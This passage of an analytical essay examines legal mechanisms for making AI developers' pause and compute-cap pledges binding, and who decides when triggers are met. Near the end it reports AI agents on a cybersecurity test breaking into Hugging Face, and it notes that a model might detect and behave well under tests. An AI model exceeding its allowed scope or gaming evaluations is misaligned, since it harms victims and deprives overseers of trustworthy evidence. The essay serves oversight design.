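| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when it reports a failed test, including a rival's | Uncertain, because one developer's failure still halts another's work, though independent tests could support use of the rule of reason |
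| Legal requirement | Each obeys a law that requires the pause | None, because they are complying with the law |

The promises that would reassure developers most also carry the highest legal risk. A developer can pause alone without risking prosecution, but it gets no commitment from the others. A signed mutual promise would reassure everyone but might be illegal. A public statement such as "We will pause if our competitors do" falls in between. The FTC has treated some statements of this type as invitations to collude. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher whose chief executive had used an investor call to tell a competitor his terms for ending a price war. A conditional pledge of restraint could look similar, although a developer that asked for safety tests and said nothing about prices or market shares would have a better defence.

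Developers would reply that they were preventing a disaster. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a similar argument from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Developers would therefore have to show that a pause helped competition, perhaps because customers will not buy models they cannot trust. Felstead also notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience of an arrangement, so a well-designed pause might at least get a full hearing.

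OpenAI's charter shows how small the difference between acting alone and making an agreement can be. The company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. On Felstead's reading, OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the rival would have to consent to the assistance, and the two might then have an unlawful agreement.

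Amodei has asked the government for a legal waiver so that developers can cooperate. A waiver from the federal agencies would remove only part of the antitrust risk, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Congress could pass a statute that protects developers from those suits too. Developers can lawfully lobby for that statute together, since antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying even when its aim is to reduce competition.

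### Trusts, beneficiaries, escrow and penalties

A developer can usually come closest to making an irrevocable promise by giving up control of something valuable. For example, it can put an asset in a trust, whose trustees must use it for a stated purpose.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that carries no right to profits. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, who also needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The trustees cannot order a pause. If they think the company is reckless, they have to replace directors, and law professor Stavros Gadinis doubts that they could always replace a majority. Sharma points out that outside stockholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held 10% of certain voting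 shares for at least a year. At first-day trading prices, such a stake would probably have cost more than $100 billion.

The trust's power is not permanent either. Before the listing, converting its share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stockholder, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust under the new structure if they act together. Anthropic says its provisions for losing the special share are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change" (quoted in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

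A developer could set up a stricter trust, with a deed that requires the trustees to veto training runs above a cap until a resumption condition is met. Trustees who allowed such a run before then would be in breach of trust. But American courts can modify a trust when circumstances that its maker did not anticipate would defeat its purpose, and a developer would certainly argue that such circumstances had arisen.

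Third-party rights are hardest to cancel when there are many beneficiaries. If Anthropic gave each of its roughly 5,300 employees an enforceable right to the pause, it would need thousands of releases to cancel the commitment. Schelling similarly suggested betting with too many people to buy off. But a company's employees are a poor choice because many own shares and would gain from a release. A bankrupt developer could also reject the contract under American law and leave the beneficiaries with a claim for money.

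In an escrow arrangement, a neutral agent holds money or a model's encryption keys and releases them only on agreed terms. The developer cannot take them back alone, but can if the other party signs the same instruction. If the two disagree, the agent will often ask a court to decide and do nothing in the meantime.

Common-law courts will not enforce every sum that parties agree should be paid for a breach. American courts ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the other party's loss. A charity that is owed $500 million when a developer exceeds its cap has lost nothing by the breach, so the developer could have a good defence. English courts are more willing to enforce such sums and ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in performance. The drafters could avoid the problem by wording the payment as a price: "We may exceed the cap if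 we first pay $500 million." A court would be more likely to enforce that, but a developer that paid could then train the model without breaking any promise.

A standby letter of credit avoids much of this argument. A bank promises to pay the beneficiary when it receives a specified document, such as an auditor's certificate that the developer has exceeded its cap. Under American commercial law, the letter is irrevocable unless its text provides otherwise, and the bank must normally pay even if the developer protests, except in cases such as fraud. The beneficiary can still agree to cancel the letter or decline to present the certificate. A letter with no expiry date lasts one year, and one declared perpetual expires after five.

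## Irrevocable terms in court orders, statutes and treaties

A developer and a safety foundation can cancel their contract by signing another one. They lose that power if a judge orders the cap, a legislature enacts it or several governments put it in a treaty. The judge, legislature or governments must then agree to any change, but they may also be able to change the cap when the developer and the foundation both want to keep it.

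### Court orders that the parties negotiated

Suppose a state attorney general sues a developer over a dangerous release and the two settle. The developer agrees not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a judge turns the settlement into a consent decree, a court order whose terms the parties have negotiated. The judge can punish the developer for contempt if it exceeds the cap. Even if the decree says that the cap is permanent and that neither party will ever ask to change it, an American court would not treat those terms as final.

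Judges have long had some power to release people from promises made in court. A stipulation is an agreement that settles a point in a lawsuit, such as that a document is genuine. Federal judges normally hold both sides to it, but they can release one to prevent manifest injustice. A party has a fair chance of release if it stipulated to something false by mistake, but very little if it merely regrets a tactical choice.

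*System Federation v. Wright* (1961) concerned a settlement promise that was meant to last. In 1945, 28 non-union employees of a railroad sued the company and several unions for discrimination, each claiming $5,000. They settled for $5,000 in total and a decree that forbade discrimination against workers who refused to join a union. At the time, federal law banned the "union shop", in which every employee has to join. Congress lifted the ban in 1951, and in 1957 the unions asked the court to let them negotiate union shops. The trial judge refused because they had promised not to have them. The Supreme Court reversed his decision because the decree had enforced a statute that had since changed, and it held that litigants cannot "purchase from a court of equity a continuing injunction".

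Justice Douglas, who dissented in part, thought this unfair to the original plaintiffs who still worked for the railroad, since they had given up valuable claims in return for the decree. Similarly, if an attorney general dropped a strong case in exchange for a permanent cap and Congress later authorised larger models, she might lose the cap without getting her case back.

### From "grievous wrong" to a significant change

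The strictest test for changing a decree comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Swift & Co* (1932). In 1920 the government accused the five largest American meatpackers of monopolising meat and moving into other foods. The companies accepted a decree that barred them, among other things, from dealing in 144 other products, mostly groceries. Ten years later, Swift and Armour asked for permission to sell groceries because the packers now competed with one another and chain stores had grown powerful. A lower court let them sell wholesale, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by four votes to two.

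Justice Cardozo, who had earlier written that a contract clause forbidding change could itself be changed, held that a court could always modify an order about future conduct, even if the order did not reserve that power. But he required a clear showing of "grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions". The government had originally justified the grocery ban by saying that the packers could distribute groceries at almost no extra cost and had used temporary price cuts to ruin smaller rivals. Cardozo found that both dangers remained. The two dissenters thought that competition had removed them, and that the government could ask for the ban again if the packers misbehaved.

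Cardozo's method would work well for a compute cap. If a judge imposed the cap because nobody could monitor larger models, better monitoring would remove the reason for it, but cheaper chips would not. A later judge can apply the method only if the decree records the reason for the cap.

The packers failed again to change the decree in 1960, and the Supreme Court noted in a 1971 case that it still stood as originally written. But the court ruled against the government in that case and allowed Greyhound, a bus company that also dealt in food, to control Armour, because the decree restricted only what Armour could own, not who could own it. A cap that covers a developer and its subsidiaries could likewise fail to cover a company with its own large models that bought the developer.

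Sixty years after *Swift*, the Supreme Court adopted a more flexible test for decrees that reform public institutions in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Inmates of a Boston jail had sued over its conditions, and in 1979 the authorities agreed to build a new one with 309 single cells. The plans assumed that the number of male prisoners would fall from 245 to 226. It rose instead, and in 1989, with the building still unfinished, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The lower courts refused, citing *Swift*. The Supreme Court sent the case back to be decided under the new test. The party seeking relief must show a significant change in facts or law, and the modification must be suitably tailored to that change. A change in facts may be enough if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcement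 would harm the public interest.

The inmates' supporters objected that nobody would settle if decrees became easy to change. The court replied that plaintiffs would still want to avoid the risk of losing, and that an order won at trial could also be modified. That reply is less reassuring for a pause, where one developer may settle mainly because it expects a rival's decree to last.

A developer cannot be certain which test a court would apply. *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997) found lower courts divided over whether to use the flexible test outside cases about public institutions. The parties can reduce this uncertainty by writing their own test into the decree, though a judge could still depart from it.

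Both tests interpret a power now found in Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b)(5). The rule lets a judge release a party from a judgment that it has satisfied, from one based on an earlier judgment that another court has reversed, or from one whose continued application is "no longer equitable". The Supreme Court made clear in *Horne v. Flores* (2009) that the last ground is independent of the first. In 2000 a federal judge had found that Arizona's funding for pupils learning English in the town of Nogales was arbitrary. The state later incurred more than $20 million in fines before its legislature increased the funding. The lower courts asked whether the new funding satisfied the original order. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they should have asked whether Arizona was still breaking the law, because the schools might have improved in other ways, such as through better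 teaching methods and smaller classes. The dissenters thought the lower courts had already looked beyond funding.

The majority also worried that officials sometimes welcome a lawsuit because a decree lets them impose their policies on their successors. A sympathetic administration could use a decree to protect a compute cap from the next administration, which might make a later judge suspicious of the decree. The concern applies most directly to orders against governments, so a decree that bound only a developer would be less vulnerable to it.

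### A review that can tighten the terms

Changed circumstances can also justify a stricter order. In 1953 a judge found that the United Shoe Machinery Corporation had monopolised the market for shoemaking machines. The government wanted to split the company into three, but the judge tried milder remedies, such as making it offer its machines for sale as well as for lease. He ordered both sides to report on 1 January 1965 on whether the decree had produced "workable competition". The government reported that the company still dominated the market and asked the judge to split it in two. He refused because the government had not shown grievous wrong.

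In 1968 the Supreme Court reversed the judge. The court explained that *Swift* concerned defendants who wanted to escape a decree before it had achieved its purpose, whereas here the government wanted to achieve that purpose. "A decade is enough," it added, and told the judge to order stronger measures if the mild ones had failed. The court would have required this even without a review date, but the date set when to check the results, and the decree specified what those results should be. A compute cap could likewise begin with a moderate limit and tighten if outside testers find, on a stated date, that the developer still cannot monitor its models.

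### End dates and reopening rules in competition law

Until the late 1970s, the US Department of Justice often obtained antitrust judgments with no end date. In 1979 it began to include sunset clauses, usually of ten years. Nearly 1,300 older judgments remained open when the Department of Justice (2018) announced that it would seek to end those that no longer protected competition. In one motion, the department argued that judges should end any judgment more than ten years old unless there were compelling reasons to keep it. Most of the defendants had probably ceased to exist, and market conditions had probably changed. Courts could modify these judgments all along, but for decades nobody had the job of checking whether they still made sense.

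The Paramount decrees, the best-known of the old judgments, had restricted how Hollywood studios dealt with cinemas since the late 1940s. A judge ended them in August 2020 but kept two of the restrictions for another two years so that cinemas could adapt. A judge ending a compute cap could similarly remove the limit on model size but keep the duty to test new models for some time.

Orders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally lapse after 20 years under a policy it adopted in 1995. They last longer if the government goes to court over a violation before then. Villafranco and deLorimier (2026), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for free enterprise, call terms this long unduly burdensome and out of step with the pace of innovation, and consider the process for changing an order unwieldy and ineffective. In AI, 20 years would cover many generations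 of models.

The FTC's *Requests to reopen* (2024), a section of its procedural rules, lets anyone subject to an order ask the agency to change it. The request must show that changed conditions of law or fact, or the public interest, require the change, and sworn statements must set out specific facts in detail. The public normally has 30 days to comment, and the agency must decide within 120 days of the filing. A companion rule, the FTC's *Reopening*, also lets the agency act without a request.

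A party that asks to reopen an order may face a heavy burden. In 2021 the FTC issued an order against SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman. SpyFone sold software for secretly monitoring other people's phones. The order required Zuckerman, among other things, to pay for outside assessments of his information security every two years. He later asked the FTC to reopen the order, but it refused because he had not shown a sufficient change in conditions and the order remained in the public interest.

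Under article 9 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), the European Commission can close a competition investigation by making a company's commitments binding, for a fixed period if it wishes. It may reopen the case, on request or on its own initiative, if the facts behind the decision have materially changed, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It can also fine the company for a breach. In 2009 Microsoft promised to show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of web browsers. A software update left the screen out for more than a year, and in 2013 the Commission fined the company €561 million.

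The European Union has reused these grounds for large online platforms, in the Digital Markets Act's *Article 25 Commitments*, and for AI, in the EU AI Act's *Article 75b*. The AI article lets the EU's AI Office bind a company to commitments it offers during proceedings under the Act, and the office must reject commitments that would not secure compliance. Developers therefore have an existing way to make a promise enforceable, but probably not a promise to pause when the Act does not require it, because the commitments must serve the Act's own requirements.

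The table rewrites the American and European grounds as hypothetical terms for a compute cap. The "panel" is whoever the parties have chosen to decide.

| Model | What someone must show | Possible term for a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| *Swift* | Grievous wrong caused by new and unforeseen conditions | "The panel may raise the cap only if it is causing grave harm that we did not foresee." |
| *Rufo* | A significant change in facts or law, and a remedy tailored to it | "After a significant change in facts or law, the panel may adjust the cap as far as that change requires." |
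| *United Shoe* | Failure to achieve the stated purpose by the review date | "If outside testers can still evade our monitoring on 1 January 2029, the panel must lower the cap." |
| FTC rule | Changed conditions or a public interest that requires a different order | "We may file sworn evidence for a different cap. The public has 30 days to comment, and the panel rules within 120." |
| EU article 9(2) | A material change in facts, a breach, or incomplete, incorrect or misleading information | "The panel may reopen its decision if the facts materially change, if we break our promise or if we gave it incomplete, incorrect or misleading evidence." |

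A good pledge would probably combine several of these terms. The *Rufo* term prevents a small change from ending the whole cap. If hospitals need one large model to resist a wave of cyberattacks, the panel can allow that model and leave the cap in place for everything else. The FTC's deadline prevents indefinite delay. The European ground about misleading information matters most where the panel relies on the developer's own tests, because a developer that hid a bad result should not keep the permission it obtained. The *Swift* term is the hardest to satisfy, so it suits a limit that its makers would rather keep too long than lift too soon.

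### Why one legislature cannot bind the next

A legislature might try to avoid these tests by enacting the cap and forbidding its successors to repeal it. Britain's Acquisition of Land Act of 1919 set the compensation for land the authorities took, and provided that inconsistent terms in other Acts would have no effect. The Housing Act of 1925 gave owners of slum property less, and in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934) an owner claimed the more generous 1919 terms. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because Parliament cannot control the form of later legislation, and a later Act prevails over an earlier one that conflicts with it.

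The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a board to restrain spending on Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. The Act appeared to let Congress abolish the board only through a resolution introduced in early 2017 and passed by three-fifths of the members of each house by mid-August of that year. Congress let the deadline pass, then repealed the board by an ordinary statute in February 2018. Few people had a reason to object, since nobody had ever been appointed to the board. A compute cap would have more defenders, but they would struggle to persuade a court to keep it in force against a later statute.

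The usual justification is democratic. Voters in 2037 will have as much right to govern themselves as voters in 2027, and they will know more about AI.

### Promises to particular people

A legislature has less freedom to reverse its decisions once it has given somebody property or signed a contract. In 1795 Georgia sold about 35 million acres of land for $500,000, and nearly every legislator who voted for the sale had a stake in it. Voters removed many of them, and the new legislature cancelled the sale in 1796. By then the buyers had resold much of the land. Robert Fletcher, who bought some of it from John Peck, sued Peck, arguing that he had no right to sell it. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could repeal its general laws but could not take the land back from later buyers who had acted in good faith.

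In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the US Supreme Court held that no legislature can bargain away the power to protect public health and morals. Mississippi had sold a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years in 1867. Two years later, voters adopted a new constitution that banned lotteries, and the company objected that the ban broke its contract. The court upheld the ban.

These cases are more useful to people who want to tighten a cap than to people who want to keep one. If a state promised a developer ten years without stricter safety rules in return for building a data centre in the state, then under *Stone* the state could probably still impose those rules. But an ordinary cap gives nobody a property right like the one in *Fletcher*, so a later legislature could repeal the cap without taking such a right from anyone.

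A government may also keep its power to change the law but owe compensation if the change breaks its contracts. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count goodwill, an accounting item, towards the capital the law required. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, and regulators seized two of the three banks whose case later reached the Supreme Court. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the court held, seven to two, that Congress was free to change the law but that the government had broken its contracts and owed compensation.

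*Winstar* suggests that the government could owe damages if it writes a resumption condition into a contract and Congress later overrides it. Suppose an agency promises a developer that it may train larger models once its monitoring passes a test. The developer spends $2 billion on preparations and passes, but Congress then keeps the cap because of new evidence. The developer might claim the $2 billion and perhaps its lost profits. The agency can limit this risk by stating in the contract that Congress may extend the cap without compensation, but the developer will then invest less in passing the test.

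### The case for letting legislatures entrench

In *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged the usual rule, arguing that Congress should be able to make an ordinary statute hard to repeal. Legislatures already restrict their successors when they borrow money, sign contracts or build dams, and Posner and Vermeule saw no good reason to treat entrenched statutes differently. They also thought entrenchment was useful because people will invest in a policy only if they expect it to last. A developer might likewise move its researchers to safety work if it were sure a cap would hold for five years.

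John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky argued in 2003 that entrenchment is unconstitutional and undemocratic. An entrenched statute takes away part of a later Congress's power to make law, whereas a large inherited debt leaves Congress with less money to spend but still able to pass any law it could have passed before.

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argued that only a supermajority should be able to entrench a law. In a legislature of 100 members, 51 might pass a compute cap and require 67 votes to repeal it. After the next election, 66 members could oppose the cap and still be unable to remove it. If the cap had also needed 67 votes to pass, it would at least have started with broad support.

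For a compute cap, the replies seem stronger. The benefit Posner and Vermeule describe depends on people believing the entrenchment will hold, and what happened to the Medicare board gives them little reason to believe that. It also makes little sense to protect a specific number from revision while training methods are changing quickly.

Constitutions can entrench rules more reliably. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 puts some principles beyond any amendment, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states. Other parts can be changed with two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. The Constitutional Court reads the protected list narrowly. In 1970 it upheld an amendment that let the authorities tap telephones without telling the people concerned and replaced review by the courts with review by a body appointed by parliament. Three of the eight judges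 dissented because they thought the amendment violated the protected principles. Article 146 also provides for the possibility that the German people will freely adopt a new constitution.

Germany protects principles and leaves most of the details open to change. An AI rule on this model might permanently require human control over advanced systems and leave the compute cap to ordinary legislation. But courts would have to decide what the principle required, as they did with telephone tapping.

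### Keeping the courts out

A legislature that cannot stop its successors from changing a cap may still try to stop judges from reviewing decisions made under it. A statute might provide, for example, that an agency's finding that a model is too dangerous "shall be final". British judges have read such clauses narrowly. In *Anisminic v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1969), a British mining company that had lost property in Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956 sought a share of the compensation Egypt later paid Britain. The commission distributing the money rejected the claim because the company had sold its property to an Egyptian organisation. The statute barred courts from questioning the commission's "determination". The House of Lords held by three votes to two that the commission had misread its rules and exceeded its powers, so its decision was not a real determination and the clause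 did not protect it.

Parliament can limit court challenges more effectively by using clearer words. In 2022 it excluded most challenges to certain refusals by the Upper Tribunal to hear an appeal, even where the tribunal had made a legal error. It left exceptions for cases such as bad faith. The courts have since applied this exclusion.

American judges presume that people may challenge an agency's decision in court. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), drug makers objected to a rule that they print a drug's generic name every time its brand name appeared on a label. The Supreme Court let them sue before the government had enforced the rule because Congress had not clearly excluded review. Even when a statute clearly excludes review, courts may still hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a gay CIA employee challenged his dismissal. The court held that he could not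 challenge it under the agency's statute, which left such decisions to the director, but could still argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution.

A clause that barred courts from reviewing decisions about a cap would therefore save time in some disputes, but it would not make the cap immune from legal challenge. It could also protect a bad decision, such as an agency lifting the cap on poor evidence. A short deadline for lawsuits, say 60 days, would give developers and regulators most of the certainty they want and still let a judge correct a serious error.

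### Treaties without an exit

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) provides default rules for treaties that don't set their own. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under article 54, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. The parties to a treaty that sets a "permanent" compute cap can therefore end the cap by unanimous agreement.

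Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty that does not mention withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give 12 months' notice. In August 1997 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General's office replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed. The UN's Human Rights Committee reasoned that the covenant protects people, who keep their rights even if their government later tries to withdraw. North Korea later resumed reporting to the committee.

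If the parties to an AI treaty left out an exit clause, as Finke suggests in some circumstances, a state that wanted to leave could argue that security treaties imply a right to withdraw. The parties could prevent that argument by writing, "No party may withdraw before 1 January 2032."

Even then, a state could invoke article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must radically transform the obligations they have yet to perform. The original circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach.

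Hungary tested this rule before the International Court of Justice. In 1977 it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube. It stopped work in 1989 over environmental fears, and in 1992 announced it was ending the treaty. It cited the end of communism in both countries, the project's reduced profitability and new scientific knowledge about the environmental damage. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the court held that these changes, even together, did not radically transform Hungary's obligations. It found that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the parties could already take it into account under the treaty. It also found that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully by diverting the river on its own, and told Hungary and Slovakia, which had replaced Czechoslovakia as a party to the treaty, to negotiate.

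A state bound by a compute cap would face the same difficulty. Higher costs and a change of government would almost certainly not be enough. The state would have a better case if a hostile outsider were about to gain overwhelming military superiority, unless the parties had discussed that danger when they signed.

### Declarations by a single state

A state can also bind itself without a treaty. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced publicly that that year's atmospheric tests would be the last. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), the court held by nine votes to six that these statements bound France and that the court therefore had nothing left to decide. The statements were binding because France had intended to commit itself, even though nobody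 had given it anything in return or formally accepted the promise. The court also held that France could not claim "an arbitrary power of reconsideration".

The judgment included a reopening condition that let the applicants return to the court if something affected the judgment's basis. New Zealand tried to use it in 1995, when France prepared to resume underground tests. The court rejected its request by twelve votes to three because the 1974 case had concerned only atmospheric tests. A state that promised to stop "training runs above 10^26 FLOP" could likewise keep improving its models with techniques the promise did not cover.

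The UN International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles* of 2006, which are influential but not a treaty, set out the law on unilateral declarations by states. A declaration binds only if someone with authority, such as a head of state or foreign minister, makes it publicly and in clear and specific terms. The state may not revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms for revocation in the declaration, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

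Not every public promise by a state is binding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, found that a remark by Mali's president in a press interview did not bind his country. The two states could easily have made a formal agreement, so the court saw no reason to treat the remark as one. An American president who mentioned a pause while negotiating one with China would probably not have committed the United States. A formal declaration that the country would allow no training run above the cap before 2030 might commit it, though Congress would still have to impose the cap on companies. These principles apply only to states, so they do not cover announcements by OpenAI or Anthropic.

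### Changes that the parties saw coming

A developer that accepts a cap today can foresee most of the reasons it may later give for leaving, such as rivals catching up, training methods improving or an outside country refusing to join. Under *Rufo*, a foreseeable event can justify changing a court order. But a party that actually anticipated the event and signed anyway has a heavy burden to convince the judge that it agreed in good faith, made a reasonable effort to comply and still deserves relief. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention is stricter and excludes foreseen changes altogether.

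Legislators can repeal a statute because of something everyone predicted, or for no new reason at all. Courts are also less strict about foreseeability when the law itself changes. In *System Federation*, the railroad argued that people were already campaigning for union shops when the unions signed in 1945, but the Supreme Court was unpersuaded. The European grounds require only a "material change" in the facts, which need not have been unforeseen, although the Commission may still decline to reopen a case.

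Drafters can deal with expected changes by writing down both the forecast and its consequence. The Boston decree incorporated a forecast that the number of prisoners would fall, which helped the sheriff argue that nobody had expected it to rise. If a pledge includes the forecast "We expect our closest rival to remain at least a year behind", the developer has a similar argument when the rival catches up after six months. If the pledge instead says "We know that rivals may catch up" but states no consequence, a judge could treat that as proof that the developer accepted the risk. It would be safer to make a rival's larger model a reopening condition and add the words "even though we foresaw this".

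Such a clause may also limit the developer's other grounds for escaping the commitment. Hungary lost partly because its treaty already provided for new environmental knowledge, so a court would probably expect the developer to go to the panel before claiming that the whole agreement no longer binds it.

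## Who decides that a trigger has been met

Every review trigger, resumption condition and ground for exit needs someone to examine the evidence and decide whether it has been met. A clause that reopens a cap when a rival trains a larger model, for example, is of little use until someone establishes that the rival has done so. The people with the best evidence usually work for the developer.

### Five kinds of trigger

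| Trigger | Evidence that shows it | Who holds the evidence | How a party can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The calendar and, for a delay, records of when training began | Everyone has the calendar, but only the developer has the records | Redefine what counts as the start of training |
| Measured capability | Test results | The developer and any outside testers it admits | Test half-heartedly, or repeat the test until the model passes |
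| Incident | Logs, transcripts and victims' reports | The developer and sometimes the victim | Classify the incident as minor, or investigate slowly |
| Rival's conduct | Released models, announcements, large chip purchases | Mostly the rival | Treat a rumour as proof in order to escape the pledge |
| Change in law | The published statute or judgment | Everyone | Lobby for the change, or dispute what it means |

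A developer can make a dangerous model more likely to pass a test by repeating the test and reporting only the best result. If the test catches the model nine times in ten and the results are independent, the model has about a 41% chance of passing at least once in five runs. The pledge can prevent this by requiring the developer to register each test in advance and report every result.

The developer may not be the first to know about an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A pledge should therefore let victims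 report an incident, and the deadline for a review should run from the first report by anyone.

A rival's conduct is the hardest trigger to establish, and a developer that wants to leave a pledge has a motive to believe the worst of its rivals. The evidence should therefore come from someone other than that developer.

### When the measuring instrument fails

METR's "time horizon", which looks like a natural basis for a capability trigger, is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model would therefore have met a one-hour trigger set at 50% success, but not one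 set at 80%.

Models have since become too capable for the test to measure reliably. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated some of the runs. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post before publication.

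Suppose a pledge had set a trigger at 40 hours. The developer could now truthfully say that nobody had shown its model to be above the threshold, and could keep saying so however capable the model became. The drafters can avoid this by also requiring a review if the testers declare that measurements near the threshold are unreliable. A perplexity threshold would need a similar rule, since perplexity misses many gains in ability.

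### What a positive test shows

Even a working test makes mistakes. Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous capability, and a test catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Of 1,000 new models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 270 flagged models, or one in three, are dangerous.

A second test with the same error rates helps if its mistakes are independent of those of the first.

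| Rule | Dangerous models flagged, out of 100 | Safe models flagged, out of 900 | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags the model | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Both tests flag it | 81 | 36 | 69% |
| At least one of two tests flags it | 99 | 324 | 23% |

Requiring both tests to agree makes a flag much more reliable but misses 19 of the 100 dangerous models. Acting on either flag misses only one but raises 324 false alarms. A pledge can get most of the benefit of both rules by halting work when both tests flag a model and starting a review when only one does.

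Suppose a mistaken halt costs the developer $100 million and a review costs $2 million. Halting on either flag would produce 324 mistaken halts, at a cost of $32.4 billion. The combined rule would produce 36 mistaken halts and 306 reviews, at a cost of about $4.2 billion. Only 18 of the 306 models under review are dangerous, so halting them would usually be a mistake, but a careful review could find the 18. A trigger for review can be looser than a trigger for a halt because a false alarm costs much less. The developer should not release a model while it is under review, since it may be one of the 18.

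How often a flag is right depends on how common dangerous models are. If 1% of models were dangerous, a single flag would be right about 4% of the time, compared with about 82% if half were. A pledge that fixes its response to a flag for many years may therefore be too strict at first and too lax later.

The assumption that the two tests are independent is also generous, because a model that recognises when people are testing it might behave well in both. If the tests always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing, and a flag from both would still be right only one time in three. Drafters should prefer two different kinds of evidence, such as a laboratory test and records of how staff use the model, to two versions of the same test.

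### Six possible deciders

| Decider | What it can see | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Everything the company knows | Can act within hours | Loses revenue and ground to rivals if it stops |
| Board or trust | Mostly what management shows it | Can overrule or replace managers | Meets occasionally, and directors owe duties to the company |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Internal systems, as far as the developer allows | Technical skill and no stake in the product | Usually cannot order a halt, and may lose access |
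| Auditor | The records its contract covers | Checks conduct against a written standard | The developer usually chooses and pays it |
| Agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Can penalise a breach | May lack specialists or face political pressure |
| Court | The evidence that the parties present | Independent, and can compel testimony | Slow, and acts only once somebody sues |

A company can let outsiders establish the facts while keeping the decision about how to respond. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that dealt with automated AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that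 Anthropic had relied substantially on evidence it did not publish, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic's management still makes the final decision, so METR's finding did not oblige anyone to act. A stricter pledge could require a response to such a finding, for example by making the board reconsider the decision within 14 days.

Courts are better suited to ruling on whether a developer broke its pledge than to deciding whether a current training run should stop. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A judge can test that allegation thoroughly, but only long after the agents have acted.

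### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are an example of management alone deciding. On 7 August, after the Hugging Face attack, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of capability in its safety framework. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

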